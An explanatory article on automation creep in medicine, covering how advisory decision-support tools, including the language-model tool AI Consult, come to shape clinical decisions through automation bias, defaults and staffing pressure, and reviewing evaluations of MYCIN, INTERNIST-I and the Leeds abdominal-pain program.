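# Automation creep in medicine: how advisory tools come to make clinical decisions, and what earlier decision-support systems show

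## Clinical decision support and what automation creep means

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, and the clinician is formally free to ignore the advice. Automation creep is the gradual transfer of such a decision from the clinician to a tool that a hospital or practice introduced to give advice. This can happen formally, through a rule change, or informally, when clinicians stop doing the work that an unchanged rule depends on.

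*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces questions about physician autonomy, and about who is at fault when a doctor follows a computer's bad recommendation, to the first such programs in the 1970s. Evidence since then on whether clinicians defer to computers is mixed. Clinicians dismiss the great majority of the warnings that hospital computers show them, which suggests they have not given up their own judgement. But when experimenters deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice, many followed it.

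### Five examples of decision support

In the traditional design described by Sutton and colleagues, software matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised body of medical knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation, and the clinician makes the decision. The knowledge may be a set of if-then rules written by experts or a statistical model that finds patterns in past records. Early programs such as MYCIN were time-consuming to operate and seldom used outside universities. Electronic records brought decision support into wider use, and by 2013 an estimated 41% of US hospitals with such records also had decision support.

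Clinical decision support includes many kinds of tools. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, repeats a list that includes alerts, diagnostic aids, order sets (bundles of orders for a given condition) and documentation templates. A template determines which questions the clinician answers, even though it contains no assessment of the patient.

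A **risk score** estimates the chance of an event. For example, software can use the vital signs and laboratory results in a patient's record to compute how likely the patient is to have or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Emergency departments now use such models as part of their standard workflow, according to the online handbook chapter *Clinical Domain*.

A **drug-interaction alert** appears when a prescriber orders a medicine that may react badly with another the patient takes. Up to 65% of hospital inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful combination, according to a figure cited by Sutton and colleagues. Products differ in which pairs they flag and in whether the warning interrupts the prescriber. Prescribers can dismiss most alerts with a click, but a hard stop blocks the order until the clinician changes it or obtains an exception.

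An **image marker** marks a suspicious spot on a scan, such as a possible nodule on a chest X-ray. Radiologists call this computer-aided detection.

A **default order** is an option that takes effect unless the clinician changes it. If the order form for pneumonia opens with a seven-day course of antibiotics already selected, a prescriber who signs it without changing the length has ordered seven days. Richardson (2020), a physician, warns that this kind of behavioural design has powerful effects, and argues that organisations should test any version that could harm patients before rolling it out.

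A **language-model consultation** is the newest of the five. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool named AI Consult for its clinical officers. Clinical officers deliver most primary care in Kenya and qualify through three years of training and a year's internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool. Each time the clinician finishes a key field in the record, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, and the clinician can open or ignore it. A red pop-up means a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to follow it. In one case, a red pop-up led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

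### How clinicians respond to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces commission errors, as when a clinician prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it, and omission errors, as when a radiologist misses a tumour because the software did not mark it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. This is a concern because a normal result also allows a busy reader to move on to the next case.

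Automation complacency is a tendency to check a machine less closely over time because it has usually been right. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how much weight a clinician gives to a single output. Improving a tool can make complacency worse, because clinicians check less carefully when errors are rare and may miss the ones that remain.

Alert fatigue looks like the opposite problem. Clinicians who receive many alerts of little use become less responsive to them. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US patient-safety site PSNet, cites a hospital where the monitors on 66 intensive-care beds generated more than two million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. Overrides are often correct, since most of these warnings are clinically trivial, but there is a danger that clinicians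 will also override the few important ones out of habit.

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency in reading studies without an algorithm. Deskilling matters to automation creep because a clinician who can no longer do a task is poorly placed to check the tool's work.

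### Three routes by which a decision moves

**Formal transfer** happens when a statute, hospital protocol or software setting removes the clinician from the decision. The result is an autonomous system, whose output takes effect without a clinician approving the individual case. This route is the easiest to observe because it leaves documents behind. Evidence for it would be a written permission, together with logs of orders or messages that went out without a clinician's approval. If the rules required approval in every case and the logs matched, that would count against it. Both the rules and the logs are needed because a product's description may not show how a given clinic has set it up. For example, the handbook chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that some tools for managing a doctor's inbox draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, also send them.

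**Transfer in practice** does not change the rule. The clinician still signs off on the machine's output but no longer checks it. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, distinguishes tools that sharpen a clinician's perception, as a microscope does, from tools that take over work and leave the human to monitor the result. The second kind makes this transfer more likely. AHRQ likewise describes a change of role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer" and cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

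A radiologist who reads the film, compares the reading with the software's and then decides has kept the decision, so reviewing a tool's output is not in itself creep. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove much either, because an accurate tool and a competent doctor will agree about most patients. Cases where the tool is wrong are more informative. If clinicians approve its wrong outputs about as often as its right ones, their review is not filtering out errors. Approvals that take two seconds, or that come without anyone opening the chart, also suggest a lack of scrutiny. If clinicians reject wrong outputs far more often than right ones, for reasons they found in the patient's record, that is evidence that they still make the decisions in practice. A draft Utah law of November 2026, quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026),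 sets a similar standard for real review by requiring a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

By this test, a high override rate is less reassuring than it seems. Someone who dismisses every alert unread has kept the decision but is not checking anything, and may sign a pre-filled order just as quickly. A trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the software's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Across all 1,000 alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They had not handed over the decision, at least where the software raised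 a serious alarm, but the panel judged their response clinically justified in only 284 cases.

**Pre-emption** occurs earlier, when the tool determines what the clinician sees, asks or can choose from before they make a decision. The clinician may then choose freely and carefully, but from options that software has arranged. In some radiology departments, a preliminary AI reading is ready before the radiologist opens the queue. In fertility laboratories, a program named iDAScore ranks embryos for transfer, so a doctor who consults it starts from a ranked list. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* presents iDAScore as one of the tools in a drift from advising towards acting.

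Researchers can test for pre-emption by changing only the arrangement. For example, they can switch the default from seven days to five, reorder the list, or show the marker only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. If decisions shift although the patients and doctors are comparable, the arrangement was partly determining them. Unchanged decisions, or clinicians regularly ordering things that were not on the menu, are evidence against pre-emption. Ordinary records are a poor guide because when nobody asks a question, there is no override to log.

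Penda's developers first considered running the model only when a patient left the consulting room for the pharmacy or laboratory. But Korom and colleagues report that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it, so the developers moved the check earlier. Earlier advice can more easily change the plan, which makes good advice more useful but also gives bad advice more influence. Over the study, the share of visits that drew an initial red response fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians were improving their own practice. Clinicians may also have learned which entries avoid a red response, and the count of red responses can't distinguish these explanations. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, which supports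 the view that practice improved. But those physicians judged the visits from the written notes that the software had commented on.

### From A0 to A4

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale for the authority that a clinical system holds. The level depends on whether the system may execute an action and whether a human must first authorise that action for the case at hand. The table gives the level of each of the five examples and adds illustrations for the two levels that none of them reaches.

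| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A sepsis score that displays a number and nothing more |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | A drug-interaction alert; an image marker; AI Consult |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | A pneumonia order with a default course, awaiting signature |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | An inbox tool that sends routine replies by itself within set limits |
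| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software that runs a patient's treatment over time and revises it |

Two boundaries matter most. The first, between A1 and A2, is what Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the software prepares an action that is ready to execute, and a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation for that case before it goes out. A clinician who accepts the advice at A1 still has to write the order, but at A2 accepting takes only a signature, so disagreeing becomes the option that takes more work. The second, between A2 and A3, is the delegation boundary, above which the system may execute without anyone approving the case at the time. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also places its critical transition at the step from advice to delegated execution.

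The level applies to a specific task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels. A sepsis model that displays a number is at A0. If it recommends antibiotics it is at A1, and if it opens a completed antibiotic order it is at A2. Defaults can fall on either side of the delegation boundary. The pneumonia form requires a signature, but a repeat blood test that goes to the laboratory every morning unless someone cancels it runs without anyone approving that day's test, so it fits A3 better. Hard stops have no obvious place on the scale, because it measures permission to act and they execute nothing, though they can block or delay what a clinician has decided to do.

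The scale tracks formal transfer well but is less sensitive to the other two routes, because Liu and Liu describe a system's influence on the decision separately and do not use it to set the level. In the first version of AI Consult, for example, the clinician had to click a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024, and *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found that they used it mainly for challenging or unclear cases. The second version, from January 2025, reviews every visit automatically. Both versions are at A1, although in the second the clinician no longer chooses which patients the software comments on.

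A system labelled A2 can in effect run at A3 if clinicians sign its orders without reading them, because authorisation at A2 has to be informed. Liu and Liu propose controls to keep human review effective, but their scale is still a proposal, and they say independent evaluators have yet to establish whether different people would classify the same system the same way.

### Creep and the deliberate decision to automate

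Automation can still benefit patients. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital in Heidelberg that had to switch many inpatients from their usual medicines to equivalents on its own list, and found that one substitution in five was wrong. The hospital built an algorithm into its ordering system. In a test on 202 medication consultations, the software could make 91.6% of the switches (about 185) automatically with no errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to roughly 1.6% (three divided by the number of trials, the usual 95% bound), which is still far below the earlier 20%.

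The Heidelberg hospital chose a task, measured how badly the existing process did it, and tested the software on the same task. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar approach on a larger scale, in which software acts alone for some patients and supports the clinician for the rest. In both cases, people decide openly and in advance how to divide the work between software and clinicians. Automation creep produces a similar division, either without anyone choosing it or through a series of small permissions, each of which seems to follow from the last.

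A formal transfer can be of either kind, and a good way to tell which is to check how the tool was being used when the supporting evidence was collected. A tool that performed well as an adviser did so with a clinician deciding whether to follow its advice. Agweyu and colleagues found no safety signal in their trial of AI Consult, where clinicians could disregard any recommendation. Among the 1,000 red alerts, though, the panel judged 42 pieces of advice to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Software with permission to act on its own advice would have carried those out. A hospital that cited the trial to justify granting that permission would be relying on a test of a different arrangement, in which clinicians could still reject the advice.

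## Why an advisory tool may come to make the decision

Most of the theory behind automation creep comes from outside medicine. From the 1980s, psychologists studied process plants and cockpits, where people who had once controlled a machine by hand now watched a computer do it. Monitoring was harder than it looked, and many of the reasons also apply to a doctor who reviews a tool's output.

### The work left for the human

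*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with how engineers divide work between the operator and the computer. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates every task that a computer can handle and leaves the operator the rest, which is usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it stops working, and operators don't monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can copy down readings without taking them in. A clinician can likewise sign a prepared order without taking in what it says.

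The operator may also not be competent to check the computer's decisions. The computer is installed because it decides better than the operator, so Bainbridge calls checking it "an impossible task". If it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't confirm in real time that it has followed its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that was considered inadequate.

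Medicine often allows more time, because a scan doesn't change while the radiologist looks at it. But Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that complexity alone can cause the same problem. They say that if no clinician could assess all the factors behind a recommendation in the time available, the result is "decision substitution", even if the vendor sells the tool as support. This seems too strong for some tools, since a radiologist can look for a nodule on the scan without retracing the software's calculation. The argument is stronger for a risk score, which a clinician can't confirm by looking at the patient.

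Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The screening studies discussed later address whether doctors lose skills in this way. Operators also needed to know the current state of the process, and some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. A doctor gains a similar understanding by taking a patient's history, but one who starts from a finished summary has to build that understanding before they are in a position to disagree.

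### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead to either misuse or disuse.

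*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying too much on automation and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

The same clinician can ignore a tool's correct alerts and also miss the dangers it fails to flag. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare a condition is when they set the alarm's threshold. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drug orders are dangerous, and that software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 9 dangerous orders and 99 safe ones, so 11 out of 12 alerts are false. But of the 892 orders it does not flag, only one is dangerous. A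 prescriber who uses this software for a year has good reason to doubt its alerts and to assume that unflagged orders are safe, so they may override nearly every alert and still miss the dangerous order that the software did not flag.

This partly explains why clinicians dismiss most warnings yet defer to computers. It doesn't explain why people follow wrong advice, which seems to depend partly on how much of the task the machine has done. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. At the lowest level of their ten-point scale for decisions, the computer offers no help. At intermediate levels, it suggests one option or, higher up, acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At the highest level, it decides everything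 and ignores the human.

Liu and Liu's levels, from A0 to A4, record what a system may do. The four stages also show how much of the decision process is automated before the clinician is involved. A sepsis score automates the analysis, while a recommendation to give antibiotics also automates the choice of treatment. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the analysis.

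### Following advice that is wrong

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

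Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Even so, they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 in the other group. A hospital that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but would not see that people missed most of its mistakes.

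The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This fits the explanation that Skitka and Mosier favour, in which people use the aid's prompts as a shortcut to save the effort of looking. But students in a simulator have less at stake than a doctor with a patient, so their error rates may not carry over to clinicians, whom other experimenters have tested directly.

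Other researchers put more weight on excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without consulting the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. More time, or a prompt to open the chart, might help a doctor who never looked at an abnormal blood result, but it would do little for one who saw the result and assumed the software was right.

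Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that some errors, such as those of an operator with an unreasonable workload, are not automation bias. Working conditions affect complacency too. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. A hospital controls the last two conditions, so the problem is not purely psychological.

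### What review is worth: an illustration

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A tool misses 10 of them, and a clinician working alone would miss 20. The clinician reviews all 1,000 cases after the tool does and can add diagnoses it missed.

If the clinician independently catches 80% of the tool's misses, 2 patients remain undiagnosed. If reliance on the tool cuts that share to 30%, 7 remain undiagnosed. At two minutes a case, the review takes about 33 hours either way, so each extra detection takes about 4 hours of a clinician's time when the review is careful and about 11 when the clinician relies on the tool. The third row of the table adds a better tool that misses only 4 patients.

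| Tool's misses | Share the clinician catches | Extra detections | Patients still missed | Review hours per extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 28 |

The 80% figure holds only if the patients who are difficult for the tool are not the same ones who are difficult for the clinician. If both tend to miss the same faint tumours, even a conscientious clinician will catch fewer of the tool's misses, so a low catch rate does not prove that the clinician is relying on the tool.

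The better tool can leave more patients undiagnosed. If it misses 4 patients and a clinician who relies on it catches 30% of those misses, an average of 2.8 patients go undiagnosed, compared with 2 when a careful reviewer catches 80% of the worse tool's misses. At the 30% catch rate, the better tool's misses would have to fall below about 2.9 before patients benefit. Such a drop in the catch rate is plausible because reliable tools give reviewers little practice at finding errors. At 30 cases a day, a reviewer would encounter one of the worse tool's misses about every three days and one of the better tool's about every eight. Reviewers may not recognise these misses, and may never learn that they overlooked them.

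The manager who pays for the review sees a log of 33 hours of work and 3 corrections. The log would look much the same whether the tool missed 10 patients and the clinician caught 30% of them, or the tool missed 4 and the clinician caught 80%. Few corrections could therefore mean a poor reviewer or an excellent tool. To find out which, the hospital would need a separate check, such as having another clinician read a sample of cases without seeing the tool's output.

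Without that check, the review seems to find very few errors for the time it takes. The manager may then reduce the time allowed per case, and clinicians with less time will probably catch even fewer errors, which makes the review look worse in the next log. This creates a feedback loop, because reliance on the tool lowers the measured value of review, and the low value becomes an argument for removing it. In the example, ending the review would lose the 3 detections per 1,000 patients that the log records, while restoring careful review would gain 5 that the log does not show.

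### Pressures from the organisation

A clinician who wants to review a tool's output carefully may not have the time. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes the "verification work" that these tools create. When software flags a patient as high risk, the clinician often has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even if their own assessment was already clear. Modi complains that hospitals add these tasks without taking others away. Accepting the output quickly is then an easy way to save time.

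Staffing can make this permanent. A hospital that buys a tool to save time may give clinicians more cases or leave posts unfilled before measuring how long proper review takes. In the example above, careful review needed 33 hours, but a rota that allows 30 seconds a case provides about 8. Reminding clinicians to be vigilant won't make up the difference. Janhonen and colleagues expect productivity pressure to lead clinicians to adopt recommendations with little or no assessment of their own.

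Payment can have the same effect, since a clinician paid per case earns less by spending longer on each one. Insurers also have reasons to prefer some outputs. Janhonen and colleagues mention a lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare over an algorithm that, according to the claim, consistently selected the cheapest discharge plan. They give the example of a patient who can't walk on level ground, whom an algorithm might send home for physiotherapy because it has no information about the stairs up to the apartment. A clinician with time to ask about the patient's home would find out about the stairs.

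Disagreeing with a tool may also take more work than agreeing with it. A default already makes acceptance easier, and Modi reports that some organisations track override rates and that some clinicians feel they must explain themselves more when they ignore advice than when they follow it. Following the advice can then seem safer than using one's own judgement, although Modi's article is an argument about management and does not measure how often this happens. Doctors have a reason to defer, since they can point to the software if they follow a wrong warning, but overriding a correct one leaves a record that they were warned.

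Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. The department's guideline tells her to use a new AI system, which she believes diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% probability of condition A, which fits the symptoms, so she starts treatment for A. The patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system might have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. Under ordinary negligence principles, she could still be liable if a specialist would have made the right decision. Fear of liability could therefore make clinicians either more or less willing to defer to an AI system, and researchers have used mock juries to study whether following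 or rejecting its advice attracts more blame.

Clinicians can also bring about more automation by ignoring a tool. When prescribers dismiss most of a hospital's alerts, the hospital should remove the poor ones. But if it decides that the alerts are good and prescribers are too tired of them to notice, a default or a hard stop may look like the obvious solution, because neither relies on anyone reading a warning. A prescriber who used to dismiss a dosing alert then finds the recommended dose already filled in, or can't place the order without an exception.

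Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. A hard stop enforces the computer's choice in a similar way, without a manager present. Whether patients benefit depends on why prescribers were overriding the alert. If they were right to dismiss it, the bad advice did little harm until the hospital made it difficult to refuse.

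### When deferring is the right decision

If a tool is more accurate than the clinician, deferring to it may be the best policy. Holm and colleagues expect hospitals to adopt such systems once they make fewer errors than clinicians, well before they are perfect. In the worked example, a clinician would miss 20 patients by ignoring the tool and 10 by accepting all its outputs. A reviewer improves on the tool only if they can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

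Reviewers can also introduce errors. The example assumed that the clinician only adds diagnoses, but real reviewers remove them too. The tool correctly identifies 90 patients. If the reviewer catches 3 of its misses and wrongly overrules 3 of those 90, the review has gained nothing in detection. Even a reviewer who catches 8 misses does more harm than good, on this measure, by wrongly overruling more than 8 correct findings, or about 9% of them. (Removing the tool's false alarms, which the example leaves out, could still justify the review.)

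Some evidence from outside medicine supports this worry. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its advice even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Some overrides that look like independent thinking may be algorithm aversion.

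A tool's reliability may not justify checking it less, even when attention is limited and other patients need it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a flight simulation to calculate how operators should divide their attention when one of their tasks is automated, and found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Earlier participants who had worked with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that incurred larger penalties than other participants' monitoring did. The result depends on the penalties assumed in the model, which would be different in a clinic.

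The case for deference is weakest when the clinician has information that the tool lacks. Holm and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting deaths from pneumonia that classed patients with asthma as low risk. In the records used to build it, these patients had done well because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A doctor who knew this would be right to overrule the algorithm for these patients, however accurate it was on average. Accuracy also changes over time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites a model for acute kidney injury that produced more false positives as the condition became less common. A comparison that justified deference one year may therefore not justify it a few years later.

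A doctor also needs more than a probability to choose a treatment. Even if the chest-pain system's 76% were perfectly calibrated, about one in four patients with that result would have something other than condition A. The junior doctor could accept the figure and still ask what the treatment would do to those patients.

Jovchevski and colleagues object to deference to the machine on moral grounds, arguing that it interferes with a professional's autonomy and compromises a duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. However, they are objecting to trust that the machine has not earned. If good evidence showed that clinicians' corrections were leaving more patients undiagnosed, it is hard to see why patients should be worse off for the sake of that duty.

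### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could apply to the same clinic. Justified deference and automation bias are especially easy to confuse, since both produce high agreement with the tool. They are easier to tell apart in cases where the tool is wrong and the clinician had the information to see the error.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
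|---|---|---|
| Rare errors weaken monitoring | Clinicians catch a smaller share of a tool's errors as errors become rarer | A steady catch rate as the tool improves |
| The output replaces the search for evidence | Clinicians who follow wrong advice have usually not opened the contrary evidence | They opened it and followed the advice anyway |
| Clinicians trust the tool too much | They follow wrong advice after seeing contrary evidence, and do so less once they learn the tool's true error rate | Learning the error rate makes no difference |
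| Skills fade | Clinicians do worse without the tool after a period of using it | Unaided performance holds steady |
| False alarms cause disuse | Clinicians respond to more of the important alerts after a hospital removes the trivial ones | They respond no more often |
| Effort and blame favour acceptance | Acceptance rises when disagreeing takes more clicks or more explanation, with the same advice | Acceptance stays the same |
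| Ignored advice leads to enforcement | Hospitals turn frequently overridden alerts into defaults or hard stops | Hospitals mostly delete or improve those alerts |
| Reliance leads to removal of review | Hospitals cut review after logs show few corrections, without measuring what reviewers missed | Hospitals measure the misses before they decide |
| Deference is justified | Patients do at least as well when clinicians accept the tool's output as when they review it | Independent review prevents more errors than it adds |

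## Tests of programs against doctors, from MYCIN to language models

Deferring to a tool makes sense when the tool is more accurate than the clinician, and researchers have compared the two since the 1970s. They usually give a program and a group of doctors the same cases and have experts mark the answers. Several early programs matched or beat doctors in these tests, but few doctors adopted them.

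### How the early programs worked

Researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify serious infections and choose antibiotics. *Analysis of a Multilevel Diagnosis Decision Support System and Its Implications* calls it the first prominent computer-based system for clinical consultation. It held specialists' knowledge in several hundred if-then rules. In plain English, one of them was:

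> If the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, the specialists' estimate of how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. A second rule gave 0.7 for the same organism if the patient had a primary bloodstream infection, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. When both rules applied, the second added 70% of the difference between 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, finding the relevant rules and prompting the doctor for the facts they required. A doctor who doubted the answer could ask to see the rules behind it.

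INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to cover all of general internal medicine. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)*, recalls that its founders, computer scientist Harry Pople and physician Jack Myers, first tried to base the program's diagnoses on the mechanisms of disease. They gave up after a year, around the time Miller joined, because the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. The team instead wrote a profile of each disease, listing a finding only if two separate groups had reported it first-hand.

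The program then scored each disease against the patient's findings. Each finding in a disease's profile had an evoking strength from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a frequency from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had an import from 1 to 5, for how important it was to explain. A disease gained points for the patient's findings that suggested it. It lost points for expected findings the patient lacked and for important findings it left unexplained. The program compared the leading disease with others that could explain the same findings, and asked questions to distinguish between them.

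Tim de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds chose a narrower problem, acute abdominal pain. Hasman explains in *My Journey Through the Field of Medical Informatics* that the condition is common, has relatively few possible causes, and usually leads to surgery that reveals the cause. The program used Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of each disease as findings come in. The starting probabilities and the frequency of each symptom in each disease came from a database of 600 patients.

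As a simplified example, suppose appendicitis accounts for a quarter of cases, so the odds are 1 to 3. The patient has one finding that is three times as common in appendicitis as in the alternatives, and another that is twice as common. Multiplying 1/3 by 3 and by 2 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. The multiplication assumes the two findings are independent. If they usually occur together, the program counts much of the evidence twice.

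### Results from 1972 to 1994

De Dombal and colleagues tested the Leeds program on 304 patients as they came into hospital (*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, 1972). The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, evaluated MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments chosen by MYCIN, by five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty and by several less senior people, without knowing which came from the computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the individual faculty members, so MYCIN led the best of them by two ratings out of 80. Scores were low for everyone because experts often rejected each other's prescriptions, so a program could hardly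 have scored much higher, whatever its effect on patients.

*Internist-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a test of INTERNIST-I on harder cases. The 19 cases came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which an expert works through a difficult case before a pathologist gives the answer. The patients had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. The program found 25, slightly fewer than the 28 found by the doctors who had treated the patients and far fewer than the 35 found by the experts who discussed the cases.

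*Computer Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a study of the Leeds program in eight hospital centres, with data on 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors. After the program was installed, the accuracy of doctors' initial diagnoses rose from a baseline of 45.6% to 65.3%. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and observed mortality fell by 22%.

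The computer may not have caused all of the improvement, because the doctors also had to record symptoms on a structured form. Hasman notes that in the original trial clinicians' own performance improved during the study, probably because of the form and the feedback they received, and then returned to its usual level.

In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested the leading general programs of the time: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I. Experts supplied 105 difficult cases. Each program produced a list of possible diagnoses, and the correct one was on the list in 52% to 71% of cases. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that experts considered only 19% to 37% of the suggestions reasonable.

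A later review, *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled studies of such programs and found that QMR listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of cases and Isabel, a newer program, in 89%, although results varied widely between studies. But including the correct diagnosis somewhere on a list is much easier than choosing it. The programs in the 1994 test were more useful as prompts. On average, each suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

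### Why doctors seldom used them

The Leeds program took about five minutes per patient on a desktop computer and helped with only one complaint. Hasman considers five minutes far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day, since it would add 75 to 100 minutes of work. In the study by Adams and colleagues, doctors used the program in 75% of eligible cases, so they would put up with the typing when a study was organised around it. Without that support, the program did not spread widely.

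Moving a program to a new hospital could also make it less accurate. In the worked example above, appendicitis caused a quarter of cases, and the findings raised its probability to 67%. If it caused only a tenth of cases at another hospital, because local doctors referred patients differently, the same findings would raise its probability to only 40% (odds of 6 to 9). Unless someone collected local data, the program would still report 67%.

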